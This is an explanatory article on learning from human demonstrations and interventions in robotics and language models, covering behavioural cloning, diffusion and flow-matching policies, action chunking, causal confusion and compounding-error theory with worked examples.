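# Learning from human demonstrations and interventions

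## What demonstrations and interventions record

Learning from human demonstrations and interventions is a group of methods for training machines to do tasks that take many decisions in a row, such as driving or folding laundry. In a demonstration, a person does the whole task, often by operating the robot remotely, while a computer stores the sensor readings and the person's commands. In an intervention, the machine attempts the task and a person interrupts when the attempt goes wrong. Both belong to imitation learning, which *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) defines broadly as using a teacher's input to train systems that make decisions in sequence. The teacher is usually a person but can also be a slow, accurate planning program.

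Engineers use the recordings in two main ways, and in both the machine can learn only from what was recorded. Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict the person's next action. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a goal that would explain the person's actions, then trains the machine to pursue it.

### The vocabulary, with a mug

Suppose a robot arm must pick up a mug from a table and place it on a shelf. The state, s, is the situation at one moment: where the arm and the mug are, and whether the gripper holds anything. The action, a, is the command sent to the motors. A policy, π, is a rule that maps what the robot observes to an action, and today it is usually a neural network. The learner is the policy being trained. The expert is the person or program whose behaviour it learns from, and may be imperfect. One attempt produces a trajectory, the sequence s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so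 on. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in the attempt. A simplified version of the mug task has H = 4: reach for the handle, grip it, carry the mug to the shelf, and let go.

Real robots take much finer steps. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that π0, a well-known robot policy of 2024, controls its robot at up to 50 commands a second. At that rate, a ten-second attempt would contain 500 actions. A robot also has no direct access to the state. A camera image can give good evidence of an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI*). Policies act on these partial observations, though papers often write s for both states and observations.

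A reward function, r(s, a), attaches a number to each state and action. For the mug it might give 1 at the last step if the mug stands on the shelf, −2 if the mug has broken, and 0 in all other cases. The sum over one attempt is the return, and the expected return of a policy is the average over the attempts it would make:

J(π) = E[r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + r(s₃, a₃) + r(s₄, a₄)]

Suppose that a policy shelves the mug in seven of ten attempts, leaves it on the table in two and breaks it in one. Its average return is (7 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × (−2)) / 10 = 0.5. A more cautious policy that shelves the mug six times and never breaks it averages 0.6, so it counts as better. Without the penalty for breakage, the first policy would count as better, with 0.7 against 0.6.

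Small choices in the reward can therefore change which behaviour scores highest, and this is a large part of why people use human data. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) starts from the difficulty of writing a reward that always leads to the behaviour its designer wanted. The mug reward above gives the maximum reward to an arm that sets a full mug on the shelf upside down. A person who could not list every condition in advance, such as keeping the mug upright, can still demonstrate the task in ten seconds.

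Where success is easy to measure, robots can learn with much less human help. Gao and colleagues describe QT-Opt, a project in which seven arms made over 580,000 grasping attempts in roughly 800 robot-hours. Software judged each attempt by comparing pictures of the bin before and after, but washing a cup has no test that simple. By contrast, Kadam and Parsa cite ACT, a system that learned fine two-handed skills from 50 demonstrations. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison of these numbers, but few laboratories can run half a million attempts per skill.

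### Four records of the same task

A half-trained policy might fail only because it stops the gripper two centimetres short of the handle before closing it. A person could help in several ways, each of which produces a different record. In a full demonstration, the person controls every step. For a queried label, the person says what they would do in the current situation while the learner stays in control. In a takeover, the person takes control for several steps. In a comparison, the person watches two attempts and picks the better one.

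| | Full demonstration | Queried label | Takeover | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, reach | Person moves gripper to handle | Learner stops 2 cm short; person answers "go to the handle" | Learner stops 2 cm short; no human input | A stops 2 cm short; B reaches the handle |
| Step 2, grip | Person closes gripper on handle | Learner closes on air; person answers "2 cm further, then close" | Person takes control, moves 2 cm further and closes | A closes on air; B grips the handle |
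| Step 3, carry | Person carries mug to shelf | Learner moves to shelf with nothing; person answers "open, 2 cm further, close" | Person carries mug to shelf, then returns control | A moves to shelf with nothing; B carries the mug |
| Step 4, let go | Person sets mug down | Learner opens empty gripper; person answers "go back for the mug" | Learner sets mug down | A opens empty gripper; B sets mug down |
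| Afterwards | Nothing further | Nothing further | Nothing further | Person answers "B" |
| Whose actions determined the states visited | Person's | Learner's | Learner's, then also the person's | Learner's |
| Who chose the actions | Person | Learner chose those executed, person the labels | Learner at steps 1 and 4, person at 2 and 3 | Learner |

Of these, a demonstration gives the most complete record of how to do the task. According to *LA4VLA* (2026), demonstrations for the large models that now dominate robotics typically contain camera images, the sequence of actions and a written instruction such as "put the mug on the shelf". But Gao and colleagues note that images and commands capture only part of an interaction, since contact that the camera cannot make out needs its own sensor, and the command sent to a motor is not the same as the motion that followed. The record also omits the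 person's reasons, such as why they chose the handle over the rim.

Demonstrations also lack corrections for mistakes that the demonstrator doesn't make. A competent person does not stop two centimetres short of a target, so no demonstration shows how to correct that error. Pomerleau encountered this problem around 1991 while training a network to steer a van, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The human driver kept to the centre of the road, so the training data contained no examples of steering back to it.

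Queried labels cover states that a good demonstration would never reach, such as those in the last three answers in the table. But nobody executes the answers, so the labels don't record what would happen next. After the answer "2 cm further, then close", for example, nobody learns whether 2 cm was right. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, argue that this lack of feedback also makes the answers worse, because a person steering a car that does not respond reacts late and then overcorrects. They also object that many of the questions are pointless, since a decent learner would never carry an empty gripper to the shelf. At 50 commands a second, there would be 500 questions per attempt, and Celemin and colleagues consider this kind of labelling often unfeasible for humans.

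A takeover, by contrast, has real consequences because the person's commands move the arm. But once the person steps in, no one can know what would have happened otherwise. The learner might have closed its gripper on air, backed off and succeeded on a second try. The reason for the takeover is also missing unless somebody writes it down. Gao and colleagues therefore want the stored record, called the intervention log, to include the learner's proposed action next to the executed one, along with the trigger for the takeover and the outcome.

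A comparison requires the least from the person, who may be unable to operate the arm, but it also provides the least information. Celemin and colleagues note that a preference between two policies needs only one bit of information, and that the learning algorithm must then find out which decisions made the difference. Jeon and colleagues treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which contains two trajectories for a comparison and all the trajectories the person could have produced for a demonstration. If the arm had ten possible commands at each of four steps, there would be 10⁴ = 10,000 command sequences, and picking one could convey up to log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, though a predictable demonstration would convey less. The information also depends on how the options differ. If both attempts end with the mug on the shelf, the person's preference may concern speed or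 gentleness, but it gives no evidence that the mug was meant to end up there.

### When a correction looks like a demonstration

If the person takes over at step 2 and keeps control until the mug is on the shelf, steps 2, 3 and 4 contain only the person's actions. These steps are corrections, because the learner chose the first action and in a demonstration the expert is in control at every step. Anyone who received only those three steps would mistake them for a demonstration.

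The person had to start from the situation the learner's mistake created, so the first human action teaches a recovery that ordinary demonstrations would omit. The attempt also records that the learner failed to reach the handle. Gao and colleagues classify any attempt completed after human help as an "assisted episode", even when the machine finishes alone. If an engineer files steps 2 to 4 under demonstrations, the dataset keeps the training examples but loses the record of the failure.

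Queried labels and interventions yield the same data as demonstrations only when the expert acts throughout. In DAgger, a 2011 method that gathers queried labels, the robot executes the expert's action with probability β at each step and the learner's action otherwise. With β fixed at 1, the expert always acts, and Celemin and colleagues observe that the method then performs exactly as behavioural cloning. Similarly, a takeover from step 1 to step 4 yields the same states and actions as a demonstration.

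### Two pieces of information in one takeover

An intervention is any interruption of a running policy, with or without a correction. Someone who presses the stop button as the gripper closes on air judges the robot's behaviour but does not show it what to do instead. Jeon and colleagues interpret that judgement as a choice between two trajectories, in which the person prefers the motion so far followed by standing still to whatever the robot was about to do. A queried label provides an instruction but no judgement about whether help was necessary, since the person answers whenever asked.

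Spencer and colleagues find two kinds of feedback in a takeover. The decision to step in is implicit feedback, which marks the current state as bad, and the actions that follow are explicit feedback, which shows a way back to a good one. They also count inaction as information, because a person who leaves the learner alone has accepted its behaviour as good enough. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) builds on a similar observation about robot arms. People tend to step in when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, a narrow passage in the task such as gripping a handle, and to return control once the robot is through. The timing of a takeover therefore shows where the hard part is, and the actions show how to get past it.

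The decision to intervene and the actions that follow can differ in how informative they are. When an operator pulls the arm away from a child's hand, the decision is highly informative, but the withdrawal teaches nothing about shelving mugs. Timing can also mislead. If the person in the mug example had reacted one step later, after the gripper closed on air, labelling the last action before the handover as the mistake would have marked the grip, although the attempt had already gone wrong at step 1, when the arm stopped short of the handle. The decision reflects human judgement only in human-gated systems, where the person chooses when control changes hands. In robot-gated systems, the machine triggers the handover based on its own estimate of risk or uncertainty, and the person contributes only the actions.

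### From ALVINN to vision-language-action models

Pomerleau's van belonged to ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a road-following project at Carnegie Mellon University. *ALVINN* describes the late-1980s version, which trained on 1,200 simulated road images and drove a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Learning from a human driver was still a hope. A few years later, the network trained for about five minutes while a person drove at about 4 miles per hour, and could then drive at up to 20. Inverse reinforcement learning followed around 2000, DAgger in 2011, and methods that let the person decide when to take over spread in the late 2010s.

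Later datasets were larger. Kadam and Parsa trace the development from RT-1, which trained on about 130,000 recorded attempts from 13 robots in 2022, to RT-2 in 2023, the first vision-language-action model. Such a model is a large network, already trained on web images and text, that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. By 2024, π0 had about 10,000 hours of robot data. Some recent models add thousands of hours of video filmed from a person's own viewpoint, which usually contains no robot commands, so engineers must infer the actions. A 2025 successor to π0 trained on demonstrations, its own attempts and expert interventions. On the hardest of its tasks, the method more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate, but these totals do not show how much of the gain came from the interventions alone. A new robot can require little new data; Google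 DeepMind (2026) reports that one of its models adapts to a completely new robot body with a few hours of it.

Language models go through a similar stage. People write good answers to sample requests, and engineers fine-tune the model to predict those answers one word or word fragment at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or fragment, and the trajectory is a finished answer, which a person controlled throughout.

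## Behavioural cloning: predicting the expert's next action

Fine-tuning a language model on written answers and training ALVINN on a driver's steering are the same procedure with different states and actions. That procedure, behavioural cloning, needs a data set, a policy class and a loss. The data set contains N pairs (s, a), each a state from a demonstration together with the action the expert took there. The policy class, Π, is the set of policies that training could produce, for instance every possible setting of the weights in one network. The loss, ℓ, is a number that measures how badly the policy's output matches the expert's action. Training searches Π for the policy with the lowest average loss:

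π̂ = argmin over π in Π of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

The formula contains no reward, so the learner gets no information about whether an action was good. The formula also treats each pair independently, so shuffling the pairs across demonstrations would change nothing.

### Three losses and one training step

Suppose the mug's handle is 10 cm from the gripper. The expert moves the gripper 10 cm and the policy moves it 8 cm. The 0-1 loss is 0 for an exact match and 1 for any mismatch, so it would be 1 whether the policy moved 8 cm or 9.99 cm. The squared error is (8 − 10)² = 4 for 8 cm and 0.0001 for 9.99 cm. Log loss applies to policies that output probabilities, and equals −ln π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives the expert's action a in state s. The loss is 1.20 if that probability is 0.3 and 0.11 if it is 0.9.

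Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define the most basic form of cloning with the 0-1 loss, which counts mismatches with the expert's actions. Engineers rarely train on it, because a small change to the weights usually leaves the count the same and so doesn't show which way to adjust them. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that guarantees in terms of the 0-1 loss are unattainable for continuous commands, since the learner would have to match the expert's number exactly. Squared error and log loss are closely related. If a policy outputs a bell curve of fixed width around its prediction, its log loss is the squared error times a constant, plus another constant.

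A policy with a single weight, w, can illustrate one training step. The policy moves the gripper w times the distance to the handle, so at w = 0.8 it stops 2 cm short of a handle 10 cm away. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is 2 × (0.8 × 10 − 10) × 10 = −40, so increasing w reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.002, w rises by 0.08 to 0.88. The gripper now moves 8.8 cm, and the loss falls from 4 to 1.44. The policy also improves on a handle 20 cm away, which it was not trained on, moving the gripper 17.6 cm instead of 16 cm. Training a real network repeats this calculation for millions or billions of weights, using many pairs at a time.

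### Half the experts go left

Now suppose that an obstacle blocks the middle of the road. Half the drivers in the data steer +30 degrees round it and the other half −30. If the policy predicts x degrees, its average squared error is

½(x − 30)² + ½(x + 30)² = x² + 900

The minimum is at x = 0, so the best policy by this measure drives into the obstacle, which no driver did. Steering +30 would avoid the obstacle but has twice the loss, 1,800. More data from the same drivers would not help, and a 60/40 split between left and right would move the prediction to only 6 degrees. Log loss over three options (left, straight, right) avoids this problem. When the drivers split evenly, the best policy gives left and right a probability of one half each and never goes straight.

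Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, reproduced the failure on a surgical robot, using demonstrations that contained two valid ways to grasp a piece of tissue. A policy trained by regression, meaning that it outputs one action and learns from its numerical error, averaged the two grasps and never succeeded. Another policy settled on one of the grasps during training and succeeded 85% of the time. A clone can therefore succeed without learning every option the experts used, as long as it doesn't blend them.

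### Diffusion and flow matching

A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action, so different noise can produce different actions in the same state. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) add noise of a randomly chosen strength to a sequence of the expert's actions, then train a network to predict that noise from the noisy actions, the noise strength and the camera images. The loss is the squared error of the prediction. When the robot acts, the computer starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Ten steps took a tenth of a second on a gaming graphics card. In a task where the robot could push a block from the left or the right, the policy learned both approaches and kept to one throughout each attempt.

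π0 and its successors use a close variant called flow matching. It blends the expert's action a with random noise z in proportions set by t, as t·a + (1 − t)·z, and trains the network to predict the direction a − z. To act, the computer starts from noise at t = 0 and follows the predicted direction in small steps until t = 1.

Both methods minimise a squared error, so they still average, but only over expert actions that could plausibly have produced the noisy value. This keeps them from averaging left and right again. Suppose steering is scaled so that +30 degrees is 1 and −30 is −1, and z is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the blend is 0.8 at t = 0.9. If the expert went right, z was (0.8 − 0.9)/0.1 = −1, an ordinary draw. If the expert went left, z was (0.8 + 0.9)/0.1 = 17, which practically never happens. The best prediction is therefore 1 − (−1)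 = 2, and following it for the remaining 0.1 takes the blend to 1. With a perfectly trained network, positive starting draws end at +30 degrees and negative ones at −30.

A real network's output changes smoothly with the noise, so some draws near the dividing line produce actions between the options. In simulated navigation tasks, Datres and colleagues found that a flow-matching policy succeeded in 99% or more of attempts when there were two or four valid routes. On two tasks with sixteen routes, it succeeded in only 47% and 41% of attempts, although it had learned all or nearly all of the routes. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) describes a similar weakness in driving, where a diffusion clone could represent conflicting left and right turns but drove inconsistently through a city when it had no route to follow.

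It is also doubtful that these policies became popular because they can represent several options. Chi and colleagues reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow matching with plain regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both, and found a gap of more than 5% on only a handful, mostly tasks that need high precision. Replacing the flow policy's randomly sampled action with the average of 64 samples hardly changed its success rate (from 80% to 76% on the hardest task tested), which could not happen if the samples lay on opposite sides of an obstacle. Pan and colleagues attribute the flow policy's remaining advantage to computing the action in several steps, with noise added during training.

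The benchmarks explain much of this. Datres and colleagues estimate that LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks, offers at most about 1.03 distinct options per state, compared with 2.27 in their tissue data. A diffusion policy may also lose options that the data do contain. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) reports that trained policies often concentrate on a single option per observation. Averaging is a real problem, but an engineer should check that the demonstrations contain several distinct options per state before choosing a policy to solve it.

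### Predicting several actions at once

A policy that chooses randomly between left and right can make the car jitter in front of the obstacle if it chooses again at every step. At 50 commands a second, the view barely changes between steps, so the policy would choose between the same two options several times in a row. Four independent choices would all agree only one time in eight.

Action chunking avoids this by predicting a short sequence of actions from one observation. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), which introduced the ACT system, writes the policy as π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁ | sₜ) for a chunk of k actions. The robot observes, carries out all k actions, and then observes again. With k = 50 at 50 commands a second, it makes one decision per second instead of fifty, which also limits how far small errors can build up. However, the robot reacts more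 slowly. If the mug slips 0.2 seconds into the chunk, the robot carries on as planned for another 0.8 seconds.

Engineers soften that trade-off in two ways. Chi and colleagues' policy predicts a long chunk but executes only the beginning before predicting again. ACT predicts a new chunk at every step and takes a weighted average of the overlapping chunks' predictions for the current moment. If three chunks put the gripper at 10.0, 10.4 and 10.9 cm, the gripper goes to about 10.4 cm, and the motion stays smooth. Averaging works because ACT removes the randomness from its predictions when it acts. Otherwise, one chunk might go left and the next right, and averaging them would again steer the car into the obstacle.

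Trained on 50 demonstrations per task, ACT slotted a battery into a remote control in 96% of attempts and opened a sliding plastic bag in 88%, while four earlier methods never completed either task. ACT threaded a cable tie through a 3 mm loop in only 20% of attempts, even with 100 demonstrations.

### Three assumptions

Theoretical guarantees for cloning usually assume that the policy class contains the expert. A pause in a demonstration is enough to violate this assumption. If the person holds the gripper still at the handle for half a second before closing it, the data contain 25 nearly identical states with the action "stay" and one with the action "close". A policy that sees only the current state and takes the most probable action will stay there forever. One that outputs the average action closes the gripper a twenty-sixth of the way. The person's rule depends on time, so neither policy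 can express it, but a policy that predicts a chunk of actions long enough to contain the whole pause can.

Cloning also assumes that the learner sees what the expert saw. *Pixel-UMI* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations recorded without a robot. People wore a headset and held grippers with cameras, and software converted their movements into robot commands. But a person can lean and turn their head in ways the robot cannot, so the robot's camera views differ from those in the training data. During training, the team hid the worst-matched views more often, which raised average task progress by 14 percentage points.

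Forces are harder to recover from a recording than movements. Someone pressing on a box lid feels the resistance, but the recording shows only that their hand has stopped moving. On two tasks with a lot of contact, progress rose by 73 points after people corrected the robot while it worked. ACT avoids the problem by recording the position of the arm that the operator moves by hand, rather than the position of the robot arm that copies it. When the robot arm meets resistance, the gap between the two positions determines how hard it pushes.

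The remaining assumption is that the expert is worth copying. Foster and colleagues stress that their expert may be any policy, and their guarantees limit only how much worse the clone performs than the expert. A perfect clone of an expert that breaks one mug in ten will also break one in ten.

### Causal confusion

A policy can predict the expert's actions almost perfectly for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network's images show the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on, and drives badly. The other network gets the same images with the dashboard covered, so it has to rely on cues such as a pedestrian in the road, and it drives well.

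An invented example shows why training does not reveal the mistake. Suppose that 1,000 video frames contain ten braking episodes of ten frames each, and the light lags the brake by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong at the first frame of each episode and at the frame after it ends, which makes 20 errors in all and an accuracy of 98%. On the road, a car following this rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car brakes. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the structure as a hidden common cause, in which the hazard leads to both the braking and the light, so the two occur together even though the light is not a reason to brake.

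De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two simulated control problems and three Atari games. They trained two versions of the same network on the same demonstrations, but one version could also see the previous action, which the games displayed as a small symbol in a corner of the screen. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they had a lower prediction error but also a lower score.

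Wang and colleagues ran a more realistic driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with two policies, only one of which received the car's past positions as input.

| | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The collision counts vary too much to prove anything alone, but the policy that predicted better drove little more than half as far.

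Their remedy was to train one network that works with any subset of its inputs hidden, then find out which subset to hide. Prediction error cannot identify that subset, so they either let the resulting policies act and compared their scores, or asked the expert about states where the policies disagreed. Letting the policies act recovered most of the lost performance within tens of attempts on the control problems. Asking the expert was ineffective on the Atari games. The method also needs inputs that separate neatly into causes and distractions, which a camera image does not provide, and they tested it only on simplified problems.

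*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well one can predict a policy's next action from its last one. Regression policies were more predictable than the human demonstrators, as one would expect if they copied their own previous actions. Diffusion policies had the opposite fault and made too little use of the past. Training long-memory diffusion policies to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future ones tripled their average success rate.

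Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, doubt that any change to the training objective addresses the underlying problem. One of their tasks was to enter a seven-digit code on buttons, which requires knowing how many digits have already been entered. When they gave the network extra training on that count, it got better at counting in expert recordings but far worse in its own attempts, where counting accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate from 56% to 19%. They conclude that the demonstrations cover too few of the possible histories. They therefore use a vision-language model to pick out a few key moments, such as each button press, and show the policy only those. Predicting longer chunks also helped, but did not fully solve the problem.

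The same confusion arises without memory. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a two-armed robot that learned to hand over a cube by relying partly on the surroundings, and whose performance dropped drastically after a mild change of scene. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists further cases in vision-language-action models, including policies that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. Guo and colleagues also found a case that more data cannot fix. For example, if a large model commands 8 cm and a person commands 10 cm, a small network must learn the 2 cm difference. If the small network receives the 8 cm command as input, it can subtract that command, and must then learn the person's whole action from scratch. Withholding the large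 model's command solves this, but Guo and colleagues note that each such fix has worked only for its own case.

### Language models as clones

Engineers call behavioural cloning supervised fine-tuning when the learner is a language model, and they use log loss. If the model gives the three fragments of a written answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8 − ln 0.9 ≈ 1.02, which equals −ln 0.36, the log loss of the whole answer. Foster and colleagues therefore include text generation in their theory, and they test it alongside simulated walking and an Atari game.

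Behavioural cloning suits text better than robotics in some respects. A language model chooses from a fixed list of text fragments, so it can give "left" and "right" separate probabilities instead of averaging them. The next state is always the old text plus the new fragment, whereas an object can slip from a robot's grip. Earlier words are also usually a real reason for the next one, whereas a car's last braking command can mislead a model that is learning to drive.

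The analogy is weakest on the assumption that the learner sees what the expert saw. A person who writes that a bridge opened in 1932 may have looked up the date, but the training example contains only the question and the answer. If the model has no other source for the date, the loss still trains it to state one confidently. The learner copies the action without the information behind it, as with the unrecorded force on the box lid. The other assumptions carry over directly, so a model trained to imitate careless writers will write carelessly.

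### How far cloning gets current robots

Cloned policies now score close to the maximum on familiar tests. *NF-VLA* (2026) presents a vision-language-action model trained with log loss that completed 1,967 of 2,000 LIBERO attempts, or 98.35%, compared with 96.85% for π0.5, a 2025 successor to π0. Pan and colleagues trained π0 with plain squared error and still got success rates between 92.6% and 97.2% on three groups of LIBERO tasks, and 78% on the group with the longest tasks. However, such scores no longer prove much about learning from demonstrations. Guo and colleagues got 99.6% from GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, through careful prompting alone, on selected tasks from a version of LIBERO with altered lighting, cameras and layouts.

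Policies do far worse on unfamiliar or precise tasks. In Guo and colleagues' laboratory, π0.5 inserted a plug into a real socket in 10% of attempts before any human correction. *X2Real* (2026) tested four general-purpose policies on simulated tabletop tasks. One succeeded in 53.9% of attempts overall and 34.3% under the harder of two conditions. Another succeeded in under 5%, though it often completed part of the task. *MESA* (2026) moved π0 and π0.5 from real robots to a new simulator without further training, and they completed fewer than 2% of the intermediate steps. That test was harsh because the images and the physics both changed. Using larger models may not help, since *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) found no consistent gain from size among twelve models.

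### Better demonstrations, and better than the demonstrator

The quality of the demonstrations has a large effect on a policy's success rate. ACT passed a cube from one simulated arm to the other in 86% of attempts after training on 50 demonstrations generated by a script, but in 50% of attempts after training on 50 given by a person. All 100 demonstrations had succeeded, so the difference lies in how the task was done. The person handed the cube over at a slightly different place each time. In Pan and colleagues' tests on a simulated transport task, a flow policy had a success rate of 80% with data from proficient operators and 52% with data from operators of mixed skill.

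The ideal demonstrator would start from many different positions and always take the same action in the same state. Inconsistent actions make the expert harder to predict, while seeing a wide range of states lets the clone handle more situations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning becomes much more reliable when the expert's trajectories are sufficiently spread out.

A clone can sometimes do better than the people it copies, because averaging removes random errors that a perfect copy would reproduce. Suppose a handle is 10 cm away, the grip tolerates an error of 1 cm, and three people move 8, 10 and 12 cm. Only one of them succeeds, but a policy trained on squared error moves 10 cm and succeeds every time. Similarly, if people make the right choice 60% of the time at each of four steps, they complete 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of attempts. A clone that always takes the most common action completes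 every attempt, provided it has data for every state on the way. Neither effect removes an error that everyone shares, so if all three people stop at 8 cm, the clone does too.

Another approach is to label each attempt with notes on its quality. *π0.7* (2026) trains one model this way on both good and bad attempts, including some by earlier policies. The model can then learn from clumsy attempts without reproducing them. It matched specialist models on a range of tasks, and it folded laundry and built boxes faster than specialists trained with reinforcement learning. But some of that skill may have come from the earlier policies' attempts, so the result does not show that a clone outperformed its human teachers.

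All these gains come from selecting or combining the demonstrators' actions. If every demonstrator used one hand, the loss penalises a two-handed grip as an error, even if it would never drop the mug.

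## Compounding error: how small mistakes in copying grow

A cloned policy can drift into situations that its demonstrations don't cover, as Pomerleau found when training a network to steer a van. The policy's actions determine which states it reaches next, so one mistake can take it further from its training data and make another mistake more likely. The difference between the states in the training data and the states the policy reaches is called distribution shift, and the resulting growth in total error is called compounding error.

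Theorists have proved, under different assumptions, that the damage from copying mistakes grows exponentially with the length of an attempt, with the square of the length, in proportion to it, or not at all.

### The classical argument

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the argument that later work builds on. Suppose that an attempt lasts H steps and the expert earns one point per step. In states the expert visits, the clone has probability ε of choosing a different action from the expert at each step. A mistake may take the clone to a state that no demonstration contains. Its behaviour there has no guarantee from training, so in the worst case it earns no more points.

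The clone makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and then loses the points for that step and all later ones, H − t + 1 in total. Adding up over all the possible times of the first mistake gives

expected loss = Σₜ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) × (H − t + 1) ≤ min(H, εH²)

If ε = 0.0001 and H = 1,000 (20 seconds at 50 commands a second), the clone is 99.99% accurate at each step but has a 9.5% chance of making at least one mistake. When it does, the first mistake comes about halfway through on average, so the clone's average loss over all attempts is about 50 of the expert's 1,000 points. Doubling the length to 2,000 steps raises the average loss to nearly 190 points, almost four times as much, because the clone has more chances to make a mistake and more points to lose after one.

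### How much one mistake can cost

The worst case fits a robot that drops a glass, but a driver who drifts out of a lane can usually steer back. Recoverability, μ, measures this difference. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected reward for the rest of the attempt if the policy takes action a in state s and the expert acts from then on. If π*(s) is the expert's own action, then

μ = max over s and a of [Q*(s, π*(s)) − Q*(s, a)]

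μ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. For example, μ = 2 if the expert needs two steps to get back into the lane and receives no reward during them, and μ = H if a wrong turn at the first step sends the car over a cliff.

A clone's total loss is the sum of these losses over its own mistakes, so it is at most μ times the expected number of mistakes. A clone with an error rate of 0.0001 in the states it actually reaches averages 0.1 mistakes per attempt. With μ = 2, it loses at most 0.2 points instead of 50.

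The quadratic growth therefore depends on mistakes having lasting consequences. But a small μ does not rule it out, because μ measures how well the expert could recover from a mistake, and the clone may not recover as well. If the demonstrations never show a car outside its lane, the clone may not steer back, even though the expert would need only two steps. It would then make a new mistake at every remaining step and could still lose about 50 points. To get the loss down to 0.2, the clone must also be accurate in the states it reaches itself. DAgger aims for this by asking the expert what to do in those states.

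### A limit for lookup tables

Ross and Bagnell assumed an error rate, so their analysis doesn't show how much worse than the demonstrator a learner must do with a given number of demonstrations. Their worst case was a task with three states. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that a clone would learn that task perfectly from a single demonstration.

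Rajaraman and colleagues instead studied tabular problems, where the learner keeps a separate table entry for each state at each step and learning one entry doesn't help with the others. With |S| states and n demonstrations, they proved that every learning method has some task on which it loses at least on the order of |S|H²/n points, up to the maximum of H. Cloning a deterministic expert, one that never acts at random, loses at most this order of points. In the worst case, no other method can improve on cloning by more than a constant factor, even if it can ask the expert questions during n attempts of its own.

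*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains why the loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. With |S| states and n demonstrations, the chance that the learner is in a state the demonstrations missed is roughly |S|/n at each step. For 10 states and 10,000 demonstrations, that is 0.001. The chance that the learner has gone wrong by step t is then about 0.001t, and in the worst-case task it earns nothing from then on. Over 100 steps, the expected losses add up to about 5 points out of 100.

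A learner with an accurate model of how the world responds to its actions can do better. A driver who has left the road can plan a way back only if they know what the steering wheel does. With such a model, the unavoidable loss grows with H^1.5 instead of H². At H = 100, that is a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000. The method that achieves this copies the expert wherever the demonstrations show what to do. Elsewhere, it picks actions so that the states it visits resemble those in a held-back half of the demonstrations.

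### Counting failed attempts instead of wrong steps

Foster and colleagues show that long attempts need not make cloning harder. They first consider a deterministic expert, a policy class Π that contains it, and training with log loss. If R is the highest possible return and |Π| is the number of policies in the class, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, the clone loses at most 1.5% of R. The formula does not contain H, so the guarantee is the same for 50 steps as for 5,000 if R and Π stay the same. If every step can earn a point, R equals H, and the loss grows in proportion to H rather than H².

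The argument is simplest for policies that never act at random. If a candidate would depart from the expert's actions at some point in 1% of the expert's attempts, the chance that it matches all 2,000 demonstrations is 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. Even among a million candidates, it is very unlikely that any this bad would match them all. A candidate visits the same states as the expert until it first departs, so one that matches every demonstration very likely departs in less than 1% of its own attempts too. Even if it loses the full R in each of those attempts, its average loss is below 1% of R.

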